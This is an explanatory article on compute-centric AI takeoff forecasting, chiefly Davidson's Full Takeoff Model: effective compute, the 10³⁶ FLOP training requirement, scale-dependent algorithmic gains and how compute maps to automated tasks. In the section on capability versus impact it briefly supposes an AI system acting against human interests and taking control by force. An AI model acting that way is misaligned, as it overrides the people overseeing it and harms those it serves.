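# Compute-Centric Takeoff Models: Training-Compute Requirements and the Gap from Partial to Full Automation

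## What the model measures and where it came from

A compute-centric takeoff model forecasts how many years would pass between artificial intelligence (AI) that could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. These models tie what an AI system can do to its training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it. The main example comes from Tom Davidson of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) summarises the work, and the much longer *Takeoff speeds report* sets out the reasoning. The research group Epoch AI coded the simulation, called the Full Takeoff Model. Anyone can run it on their own numbers using Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

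Earlier writers often used "takeoff" for a later period. In Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it means the passage from human-level AI to something far beyond it. Davidson chose the period before human-level AI because most of the disagreement seemed to be about that period. Its length matters because a short takeoff leaves governments little time to respond to early signs of danger, and safety researchers little time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are still harmless. A short takeoff also makes one company or country more likely to get far ahead of the rest.

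### Counting compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as adding 3.50 and 12.20. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations per second. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 25 followed by 23 zeros. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so $3 and $30,000 are four orders of magnitude apart.

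Raw FLOP are a poor measure of progress on their own, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer of them. Davidson therefore uses effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For example, if algorithms in 2025 need a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 algorithms needed for the same job, each FLOP spent in 2025 counts as ten 2020 FLOP. The 2023 report expresses everything in FLOP at 2020 efficiency, while Epoch AI's interactive version uses 2022 as the base year.

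This accounting rests on a strong assumption by Davidson that some quantity of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train AI with the ideas of 2020 to do all cognitive work, provided that experts had two to five years to experiment with the compute. Every later improvement in algorithms reduces the quantity required. The model therefore can't represent a wholly new method that does what no amount of compute could do with the old ones. The assumption has held up well so far. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that improvements since 2020 could be measured as multiples of compute, with no break of that kind. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, also has AI taking over more tasks as the compute behind it grows.

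### What counts as a fifth of cognitive work

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes nearly all office work and much manual work. When a plumber fixes a leak, turning the wrench is physical, but looking at the leak, listening to the pipe, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what the hands should do next are cognitive. Jobs break down into tasks and tasks into subtasks, and the definition applies at the lowest level, where AI either can or cannot do each subtask.

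To say that AI can do 20 percent of these tasks, one has to decide how much each of them counts. The *Takeoff speeds report* weights them by pay in 2020:

weight of a task = total pay people earn while doing it ÷ total pay people earn

In a hypothetical economy of two people, a surgeon earns $150 an hour and a receptionist earns $20 an hour, and each works eight hours a day. The surgeon spends one hour writing emails, and the receptionist spends four. Email takes up 5 of the 16 working hours, or 31 percent, but accounts for only $230 of the $1,360 in daily pay, so its weight is 17 percent. Fixing the weights at 2020 values keeps the measure consistent as the economy changes, but it excludes jobs that did not exist in 2020. Davidson also concedes that nobody has a good way to observe the percentage directly.

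Under the definition, AI can *readily perform* a task if the engineering and the changes to working routines would pay for themselves, and if an organisation that made them a priority could finish them within a year. For example, a system that could write a clinic's appointment letters would qualify if connecting it to the calendar took three months. It would not qualify if the clinic first had to spend five years rebuilding its records.

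AI can *readily automate* a task if it can readily perform it and there is enough compute to run copies that replace everyone now doing it. If people write a billion emails a day, an AI that writes excellent emails but runs on only one machine automates almost none of that work. The copies together must write more than a billion emails of similar quality. Davidson uses this stricter standard to define both the start and the end of takeoff. In the simulations, the supply of compute for running AI seldom limits automation, though it can if training turns out to require little compute. The price of that compute also matters little. Renting a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost about $1 an hour when Davidson wrote, so matching a common estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the human brain cost around $10 an hour.

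The far end of the scale is artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that can readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AGI need not be a single system, and Davidson thinks the framework fits a collection of specialised AIs rather better.

Davidson calls the 20 percent starting point for measuring takeoff fairly arbitrary but gives reasons against the obvious alternatives. AI could pass 5 percent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, without having much general ability. At 50 percent, AI might already be transforming the economy, so the measurement would start partway through takeoff.

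AI able to do 20 percent of tasks could also add about $10 trillion a year in value if organisations used it wherever it was profitable. World output was about $100 trillion a year, and roughly half of it went to workers as pay, so a fifth of that pay is $10 trillion. The estimate is rough. It is too high in that it includes the physical parts of many tasks, which AI would leave undone, and too low in that AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced, since it would be cheaper to run. By the same arithmetic, 1 percent of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. Estimates of the AI market in 2023 ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson put the AI of that time below 1 percent.

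### From Bio Anchors to a model with feedback

The framework extends an earlier forecast known as Bio Anchors. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra split the problem in two. The first part was to estimate how much compute such a training run would take with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and drew up six biological comparisons, or anchors. One anchor is the computation a brain performs on the way to adulthood, and another is the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. For the other four, Cotra started from how much a brain computes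 each second and estimated the compute needed to train a network of similar power. The six estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, and Cotra combined them into one weighted probability distribution.

Cotra also estimated when developers could afford the required compute by extending the trends of improving algorithms, cheaper compute, and higher spending. The forecast is the year when affordable compute meets the requirement, and Cotra's median was about 2050.

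In Bio Anchors these trends continue regardless of what AI can do along the way. Yet Cotra also thought that fairly simple systems could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of economically valuable labour. This was work where the AI's performance can be judged within seconds or minutes, such as customer service calls, booking appointments and routine code. If so, there would be a period in which AI was already worth a great deal of money but still far from doing everything. Davidson built the model around that period and added two effects. Once AI shows its economic promise, investors and governments spend more on it, so training runs grow faster than the old trend. And AI that can do part of a researcher's job speeds up research on algorithms and chips before it can do the whole job. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents the result as a cross between Bio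 Anchors and economic growth models in which machines gradually take over tasks from workers, such as one by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones.

### Distance divided by speed

One identity holds the framework together:

effective compute in the largest training run = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

At the chip rental price above, a dollar buys an hour of computing at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a $10 million training run uses 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its algorithms are twice as efficient as those of 2020, the run counts as 7.2 × 10²⁴ effective FLOP. Doubling the spending, the FLOP per dollar or the algorithmic efficiency doubles this total.

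The distance to cover is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the effective compute needed to train AI for 100 percent of cognitive tasks and the amount needed for 20 percent; Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude. The speed is the rate at which effective compute in the largest run grows. So, roughly:

takeoff length ≈ effective FLOP gap ÷ average growth of effective compute

The *Takeoff speeds report* works through an example with a wider gap. In the example, training with 2020 algorithms takes 10³⁰ FLOP for a weaker AI and 10³⁶ for AGI (Davidson's central figure), which is a million times as much. If spending grows by 30 percent a year, and FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency by 40 percent each, the rates add up to 110 percent a year and the million-fold increase takes 12.6 years.

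Adding the rates works only because they are continuous growth rates. A quantity that grows continuously at rate g is e^(gt) times its starting size after t years, where e is about 2.718, and when such quantities multiply together their exponents add:

e^(0.3t) × e^(0.4t) × e^(0.4t) = e^(1.1t)

Setting e^(1.1t) equal to one million gives t = 13.8 ÷ 1.1, or 12.6 years. A continuous rate compounds at every moment instead of once a year, so it produces faster growth than the same rate compounded annually. At 40 percent, a quantity ends the year 1.49 times as large, compared with 1.40 times under annual compounding. At 110 percent, it triples. Reading the 110 percent as an annual rate would give 18.6 years instead of 12.6, so the convention matters for every growth figure Davidson reports.

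The same rule gives the growth rate in Bio Anchors before Davidson's additions. In Cotra's best-guess projections, each of the three factors grows at about 28 percent a year, for a total of 84 percent, or 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 11 years. Once spending on a single run reaches 1 percent of US output, spending growth drops to 3 percent, the total falls to 59 percent, and the crossing takes between 15 and 16 years. Davidson's two additions both increase the growth rate.

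They also make it uneven, which is why the rule is only approximate. Spending can jump and then flatten out, and research speeds up as AI takes on more of it, so the average speed over the gap is hard to know without simulating the whole path. The rule also covers only what AI can readily perform. Whether there is enough compute to run all the copies has to be calculated separately.

### Capability and impact

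The model measures what AI could do if people used it. Davidson calls this the takeoff of capabilities and distinguishes it from the takeoff of impact, the time from AI having a significant effect on the world to AI transforming it. Either takeoff could be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, making the takeoff slow in impact but fast in capabilities. Impact could also take off faster than capabilities if organisations adopted advanced AI with less delay than they adopted weak AI. In the extreme case, regulation holds AI's economic effect near zero until a system acting against human interests takes control by force.

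Impact is the easier of the two to measure, because statisticians already track gross domestic product (GDP). By AI researcher Paul Christiano's well-known definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson also uses the time it takes for annual growth to rise from 5 to 20 percent. Growth that only recovers losses from a disaster or war does not count. By Davidson's figures, the five-year average of world growth last exceeded 5 percent in 1974, so even sustained growth of 5 percent would be unusual. But GDP can lag well behind what AI can do. Building a house takes bricks and cranes however clever its designers are, and going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise GDP by much less than a factor of two.

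Davidson thinks impact is probably the more important question, but he trusts the capability forecasts more because predicting impact requires predicting capabilities first and then guessing at regulation, equipment shortages and the work of fitting AI into existing firms. The *Takeoff speeds report* admits that capability measures may turn out to be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model but not grounded in reality". The headline takeoff lengths are all capability figures and do not account for slow adoption.

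### One pass through the simulation

The Full Takeoff Model moves forward through time in small steps and repeats the same calculation at each one.

1. Multiply algorithmic efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. Convert that figure into the share of tasks AI can perform, separately for the general economy and for research, and check how many of those tasks the available compute is enough to automate.
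3. Compare the automatable share with the "wake-up" threshold, the point at which investors and governments recognise AI's potential, which Davidson sets at 6 percent of tasks. Below it, investment grows at its recent pace. Above it, investment grows faster.
4. Divide the world's workers, equipment and effective compute among three activities: making goods and services, improving chips, and improving algorithms.
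5. Calculate what each activity produces when AI does the tasks it can do and people do the remainder. Equipment has its own fixed share of tasks in the economy and in chip research, which neither people nor AI can take over, and in algorithm research computing experiments fill that role.
6. Turn the research results into better algorithms and more FLOP per dollar, turn economic growth into new equipment and larger training budgets, and go back to the first step with the new values.

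The model sets the paths of workforce size and general economic productivity in advance, while nearly all its other variables are part of feedback loops. Takeoff length is the time it takes for the automatable share of the general economy to rise from 20 to 100 percent.

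## How much training compute full automation is assumed to need

The top of the model's scale is the training requirement, the amount of FLOP that would be enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Davidson's median estimate is 10³⁶ FLOP. In his sensitivity analysis, the training requirement affects takeoff length more than any other input, including the effective FLOP gap.

Nobody could have run the experiment this definition describes, which consists of two to five years of trials followed by one enormous training run. At the chip rental price when Davidson wrote, 10³⁶ FLOP would have cost $2.8 × 10¹⁸, or 28,000 years of world output. Developers never have to pay that much, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms reduce the number of FLOP they need.

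The estimated requirement also depends on the assumption that more compute can substitute for new ideas. If AGI needs an idea that no amount of compute can replace, the requirement is infinite, and growth in effective compute brings AGI no closer.

A reviewer of Davidson's draft raised a milder version of this worry in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To the reviewer, this looked like a qualitative advance that measures of efficiency would miss, and it would not have been shocking if some such trick led to AGI within a few years. Chain of thought did become the basis of today's reasoning models, but researchers have still been able to express its value in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an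 estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, though reasoning models cost more to run. There may still be tasks on which no realistic amount of pretraining would have had the same effect, and a single figure would not show this.

The requirement also keeps some simplifications from Bio Anchors. As the *Takeoff speeds report* notes, Cotra estimated the compute for one unified system, and a collection of specialised systems that need less compute might achieve full automation sooner. But the estimate covers only compute, and a developer with enough of it could still lack the right data. The 10³⁶ figure also doesn't account for letting a trained system think longer about each problem, which Davidson guesses could shrink the necessary training run by one to three orders of magnitude,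 possibly more.

### Brains, evolution and the median of 10³⁶

The distribution comes from Cotra's biological anchors. A common estimate is that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 6 × 10²³ FLOP over the first 20 years of life. Google used more than that to train PaLM, which was not AGI, so 2020 algorithms could not learn with as little compute as a child does. For the anchors that start from a network about as powerful as a brain, the estimate depends heavily on what Cotra calls the horizon length, which is how much the system must process before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Training with a one-year horizon takes about 30 million times as much compute as training with a one-second horizon, because a year has about 30 million seconds. That choice alone moves the estimate by 7.5 orders of magnitude. The computation of all nervous systems over the course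 of evolution lies near the top of the range. The distribution is wide because nobody knows which comparison is right.

Cotra's weighted combination has a median of 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI. The *Takeoff speeds report* raises this by one order of magnitude because AGI is a harder target than transformative AI. AI could transform the economy before it could do every cognitive task. The report does not derive the factor of ten from a calculation. Davidson also lowers the probability that training would take more compute than evolution did, from 10 percent in Bio Anchors to 4 percent.

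When Davidson runs the model thousands of times with random inputs, he draws the requirement from this whole distribution. If a combination of the other inputs implies that AI can already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, he discards it and draws those inputs again. He does not redraw the requirement, because Cotra had already adjusted its distribution to reflect how far the AI of 2020 seemed to be from being transformative.

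The reviewer distrusted the brain comparisons altogether. Artificial networks have less noise than brains, perform sequential steps faster and learn by backpropagation, which calculates how each connection contributed to an error. The reviewer therefore thought a network might match the brain with 1 percent as many connections as the cortex has synapses. Such a network would have been within a factor of ten of the size of the systems then in use. This argument is speculative, as is the opposing assumption that a machine needs about as much computation as a brain to do the same work.

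### The largest runs so far and the lower estimates

The largest training run as of July 2022 used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 11.5 orders of magnitude short of 10³⁶. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a round figure of 10²⁶ FLOP for 2026, about 30 times as much, which leaves a gap of ten orders of magnitude in raw FLOP.

The remaining distance is shorter in effective compute, but estimates of how much shorter vary widely. Davidson cautiously assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would count as only 5 × 10²⁶. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which would make the same run count as nearly 10²⁹. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*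 gives a best guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50, including gains from better data and the later stages of training. If the tenfold rate had held since 2020, the run would count as 10³², four orders of magnitude short of Davidson's median.

Other forecasters assume much lower requirements. Davidson acknowledges that his median is high compared with some, and he reran the model on an alternative distribution with a median of about 10³¹. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, had a median of 3 × 10²⁹ in mind when he wrote a story in 2021 about the next five years. A 2025 re-estimate of 2 × 10³² falls between Davidson's two medians.

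| Median requirement | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Multiple of the largest run in 2022 | Cost at the rental price when Davidson wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main distribution | 10³⁶ | 330 billion | $2.8 million trillion |
| Davidson, alternative distribution | 10³¹ | 3.3 million | $28 trillion |
| Kokotajlo | 3 × 10²⁹ | 100,000 | $830 billion |

If Kokotajlo's figure is right, a determined coalition of rich countries could have paid for AGI with the chips and algorithms of the early 2020s, but if Davidson's main figure is right, the whole world could not have come close. In the simulations, lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ makes the median date of full automation about ten years earlier.

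The low estimates are becoming testable. No AI system in 2026 can readily perform all cognitive tasks. If the largest training runs are already equivalent to 10³² effective FLOP, both of the lower medians were too low. If they are equivalent to nearly 10²⁹, Kokotajlo's figure is four or five times higher, and developers will pass it soon. Judging the requirement therefore requires knowing how fast algorithms have improved, and that rate may depend on the scale at which it is measured.

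### Whether algorithms help more at larger scale

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by a single number for the quality of the algorithms. This assumes that an improvement that halves the compute needed for a small training run also halves it for a run a trillion times larger. The reviewer rated this assumption a severe flaw and argued that the benefit of a better algorithm grows with the amount of compute used.

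The evidence came from Droppo and Elibol (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained two kinds of network to predict recorded speech: the LSTM, an older design that works through a sequence one step at a time, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In both cases the loss, a measure of prediction error, fell towards a floor as compute C increased:

loss − floor = constant × C^(−α)

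The exponent α was 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for transformers, so doubling the compute removed 10.9 percent of the avoidable loss in one case and 12.7 percent in the other. The floor was the same for both. The two curves cross at about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which the reviewer calls C₀. Below that point the LSTM is the better choice, and above it the transformer is. The two designs reach equal loss when

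(C of LSTM ÷ C₀)^0.167 = (C of transformer ÷ C₀)^0.197

Raising both sides to the power 1 ÷ 0.167 gives

C of LSTM ÷ C₀ = (C of transformer ÷ C₀)^1.18

The transformer's advantage, meaning how many times as much compute an LSTM would need, is therefore (C of transformer ÷ C₀)^0.18. This is about 10 at 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,400 at 10³⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who measured the advantage at 10²⁴ and treated it as fixed would understate it at 10³⁶ by a factor of 10^(12 × 0.18), or roughly 150. The reviewer thought advances of this size might come every 5 to 10 years. Three of them would compound to a factor of several million.

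The algebra is right, but the 150 is too high even on the reviewer's own exponents. Davidson's 10³⁶ is in effective FLOP, and better algorithms are supposed to provide part of it. In Cotra's projections, algorithms, chip prices and spending contribute about equally, so physical compute would rise by eight orders of magnitude while effective compute rose by twelve, and eight orders give a factor of less than 30. Transformers also predate 2020, so their advantage is already part of the baseline, and they can only illustrate what some future architecture might do. The exponents come from small models of household voice commands, and Droppo and Elibol checked the fits over two orders of magnitude in model size and in data.

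Better evidence on language models now suggests a larger difference between LSTMs and transformers. Gundlach and colleagues trained both on web text, with models of up to about 29 million parameters, and found exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. Using the ratio of these exponents, 1.39, in the reviewer's calculation over twelve orders of magnitude would raise the result from 150 to about 45,000. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one.

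They then extrapolated to 2023 training budgets and estimated that language-model training had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and a better way of dividing the budget between model size and data accounted for another 3.7. Both changes help more at larger scale, and together they make up 88 percent of the gain, measured logarithmically. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues had put the total gain at 22,000 and treated it as steady progress over time. Much of that progress may instead have come from applying a few good ideas with increasing amounts of compute.

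The extrapolation is fragile because the largest experiments used tens of thousands of times less compute than the 2023 budgets. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to 25 percent in either direction moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves are made to match the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues also built a transformer with four components returned to roughly their 2017 form, and this result matters more for a model that starts from the algorithms of 2020. The transformer's exponent was 0.089, against 0.093 for the modern version. Over twelve orders of magnitude, that difference amounts to a factor of 3.5, so a constant multiplier describes this kind of refinement well.

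In 2020 the standard advice on dividing training compute, from Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, favoured larger models over more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the older advice wastes. Taken at face value, it gives a sevenfold waste at 10²³ FLOP and a more than ten-million-fold waste at 10³⁶, so a 10³⁶ FLOP run following the old advice would do no better than a run of about 10²⁹ FLOP following the new.

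So the requirement could shift by seven orders of magnitude depending on whether "2020 algorithms" includes a mistake that people were making in 2020. Davidson's definition gives experts two to five years to experiment and lets them correct the mistake if they find it, which they very likely would have with that much compute to try out. But the line between designing a training run and inventing a better algorithm is blurry, and the requirement depends on where one draws it.

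Several studies suggest that newer improvements depend on scale too. Forethought points to mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues credit these with a twofold gain at every scale, while two papers that Forethought cites estimate 7-fold and 20-fold gains that grow with compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several changes on two sizes of a small language model. The changes they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold across both sizes. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes further changes to training, such as growing a large model from a smaller one, whose advantage over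 an ordinary transformer grows with compute.

Other gains shrink as models grow. According to *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a better optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's connections during training) can improve the exponent at moderate scale, but the benefit fades in larger models, possibly to nothing. Gains from better data may shrink too. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a 2026 post by Patel and Han, compares model improvements with data improvements since 2019, and on a naive reading most of the progress came from the data. Davidson's model has no separate input for data, so it counts such gains as better algorithms. Yet Forethought cites a paper in which filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts those that are large enough. An error in the constant multiplier could therefore go in either direction, although the largest known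 effects favour the reviewer.

Even so, a single number can still serve as a summary. A gain that varies with scale has a definite value at each scale, and in a takeoff model that value is needed only for the largest run of each year. The correction also has a smaller effect than the factor of 150 suggests. With the reviewer's ratio, each order of magnitude of physical compute counts as 1.18 orders. At Cotra's early growth rates, physical compute rises by 0.24 orders a year and algorithms add 0.12, so the correction raises the total from 0.36 to 0.40. The 11.5 orders between the largest run of 2022 and 10³⁶ would then take about 29 years instead of 32. By comparison, lowering the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ saves 14 years at the uncorrected rate.

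Later modellers have mostly kept the single number. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which asks whether cheaply trained models will catch up with the most expensive ones, uses one coefficient for algorithms and data and argues that changes in the exponent would not change its results. Cunningham and colleagues also track one efficiency figure, but note that a fuller account would include dependence on scale.

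The summary is inaccurate when compute grows faster or slower than usual. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, but that estimate applies to training budgets that grew about fourfold a year. At a constant budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the period might have been only 20-fold. A rate of progress fitted to those years will therefore be too high if compute stays constant and too low if spending on training surges, as it does in the Full Takeoff Model after wake-up.

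## How training compute is turned into a share of tasks automated

The training requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP is for AI that can do every cognitive task, including the hardest. To simulate partial automation, the Full Takeoff Model also has to know what AI can do after smaller training runs, so it gives each task a training requirement of its own. Once the effective compute in the largest run reaches that level, AI can readily perform the task. Below it, AI can't. After a run of C effective FLOP, then,

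share of tasks AI can perform = combined weight of all tasks with a requirement of C or less

where the weights are shares of 2020 pay, as before.

Davidson illustrates the rule with a picture by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which abilities such as arithmetic, chess, driving and science are places in a hilly landscape and AI is a rising flood. The area of each place represents what people earn from that work, its height represents the compute needed to train AI to do it, and the formula gives the fraction of the land under water.

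Davidson's best guesses fix only a few points on the curve:

| Effective FLOP in the largest run | Share of cognitive tasks AI can perform |
|---|---|
| about 10³⁰ | 1 percent |
| 10³² | 20 percent |
| 10³⁶ | 100 percent |

To estimate the training compute needed to automate intermediate shares of tasks, the model interpolates between the requirements for 20 and 100 percent. Davidson describes this step in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, the forum post that announced the work. The *Takeoff speeds report* calls the procedure "a pretty hacky method" but adds that small changes to the interpolated curve make little difference to the results.

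Joining the points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale gives a rough idea of the shape. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about 9.5 percentage points between 1 and 20 percent automation, and 20 points between 20 and 100 percent. Automation in the model therefore speeds up even when effective compute grows at a constant rate. At the early Bio Anchors rate of 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, for example, the share would rise by about 3 points a year before takeoff and 7 points a year during it.

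The curve may also bend within takeoff. In one illustration, the *Takeoff speeds report* puts 20 percent of tasks at 10³¹ FLOP, 50 percent at 10³⁴ and 100 percent at 10³⁶, so the first three orders of magnitude add 30 percentage points and the last two add 50. The bend affects the length of takeoff because partly automated research speeds up the growth of compute, and a curve that rises late gives less of this speedup early on. If compute grew steadily, the length would depend only on the curve's two endpoints.

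AI and chip research has a separate curve with slightly lower training-compute requirements. By the time AI can automate 20 percent of tasks in the general economy, it might already have automated 40 percent of these research tasks.

### Enough compute to run the copies

The rule also requires enough runtime compute, the compute that runs AI systems after training, to replace everyone who does the task. The amount needed depends on the number of people doing the task, the FLOP/s an AI needs to match one of them, and any advantages AI has over a human worker. For research, the *Takeoff speeds report* puts these advantages at about 60-fold, because AI researchers would not sleep, could think faster and could all be copies of the best one.

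Automating the remaining tasks also takes more AI copies as automation spreads. If AI takes over email, the people who used to write emails may spend more time coding, so replacing everyone who codes would take more copies.

In the full report, matching one human worker takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the tasks at the 20 percent point and 10¹⁷ for AGI. Davidson's summary uses 10¹⁶ for AGI. Either way, runtime requirements span fewer orders of magnitude than training requirements. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model that takes 10 times as much compute to run takes about 100 times as much to train. A longer horizon length also increases the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to run it.

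Runtime compute seldom limits automation in the simulations because the chips used to train an AGI can then run a very large number of copies. A training run of 10³⁶ effective FLOP that lasts four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, needs chips that perform 10²⁹ effective FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the same chips can then run 10¹³ copies, or 10 trillion, which matches Davidson's figure. With the full report's 10¹⁷, they could run a trillion, which is still hundreds for every worker in the world. A comment in the forum discussion *Have you considered the quantity of inference silicon required?* makes the same comparison for a single system. At the model's default settings, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a working year of 250 eight-hour days.

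The margin is so large that correcting some big errors would hardly change the results. For example, the model assumes that 1.6 million people were doing AI software research in 2022, which the *Takeoff speeds report* says is 10 to 100 times too many.

This reasoning depends on a high training requirement, so Davidson can ignore the runtime condition more safely than forecasters who favor lower requirements. If AGI took only 10³² FLOP to train, the same calculation would give a billion copies, fewer than the world has workers, although chips outside the training cluster could run more. At 10²⁸ FLOP it would give 100,000. Davidson warns that below that level there may be too few AGIs even to speed up research much.

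High running costs could also delay automation. The model assumes that once AI can do a task, it can do it more cheaply than a person. The *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that the first system able to do a valuable task might be very expensive to run, in which case the relevant date is when using it becomes profitable.

### Trading training for thinking time

Developers with far more runtime compute than they need could use some of it to make up for a smaller training run. A model often does better when it uses more compute on a task, for example by generating many answers and submitting the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

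In Davidson's example, developers stop at a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute needed to train AGI. Their chips could run 100 billion AGIs if AGI existed. The weaker system uses the chips less efficiently, but even if it wastes 99 percent of the compute, it produces as much as a billion AGIs would. By comparison, only tens of thousands of people were working on frontier algorithms when Davidson wrote.

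How much runtime compute is needed to make up for less training is uncertain. That example assumes that 100 times less training compute requires 100 times more runtime compute. Elsewhere Davidson suggests that a training run 10 times smaller might need 100 times as much thinking. At that rate, a training run 100 times smaller would need 10,000 times as much thinking. Under Chinchilla scaling, the smaller model would use about a tenth of the compute for the same amount of thinking, so each task would take 1,000 times as much compute, and the chips would do the work of 100 million AGIs. That is plenty for research but far too few to replace the world's workforce. Relying heavily on this trade therefore brings back the runtime limit that could be ignored in the default model.

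The simulation includes the trade as an option that is off by default. Turning it on makes the best-guess dates about five years earlier. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objected strongly to leaving it off. The results are very sensitive to the setting, and the reviewer thought developers were almost certain to make the trade in practice. Davidson's draft had described a conflict between experiments, which supported the trade over a few orders of magnitude, and theory, which seemed to allow it without limit. The reviewer saw no conflict, having worked out a theoretical model in which the trade stops after about three orders of magnitude.

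The reviewer was right about what developers would do, since reasoning models make this trade whenever someone uses them. But some estimates of algorithmic progress already include the tenfold gain from reasoning models, so turning the option on today risks counting that gain twice.

### Whether tasks switch on suddenly

Under the threshold rule, AI goes from unable to able to do a task at a single level of compute. Real systems succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so researchers can measure how quickly the success rate rises as models improve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech, is the largest such test on ordinary work. It compares two patterns. In a crashing wave, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a better model moves a whole range of tasks from near-certain failure to near-certain success.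 In a rising tide, task length matters much less, and each improvement raises success a little on tasks of every length. Moravec uses the tide metaphor differently, to describe AI fully mastering easier tasks while the hardest remain out of reach.

The first version of the study, from April 2026, covered over 3,000 text-based tasks and 17,000 evaluations. The July revision covers 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 evaluations. The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. They wrote up to two examples of each task and had 5 of 41 language models attempt each example. People experienced in the work then scored the results from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them. A score of 7 or more meant the output was usable without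 edits. Most of the tasks would take a person between 1 and 10 hours.

Across all models, 60 percent of the outputs were usable as they stood, 49.7 percent matched or beat an average worker, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Longer tasks were only slightly harder:

log-odds of a usable result = constant − 0.27 × log₁₀(task length)

Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. At a 60 percent success rate, making a task ten times as long lowers success by only 6.6 percentage points. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent to over 70 percent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. They found little sign of crashing waves, although they note that Kwa and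 colleagues measured a much steeper decline in success with task length on software and research tasks.

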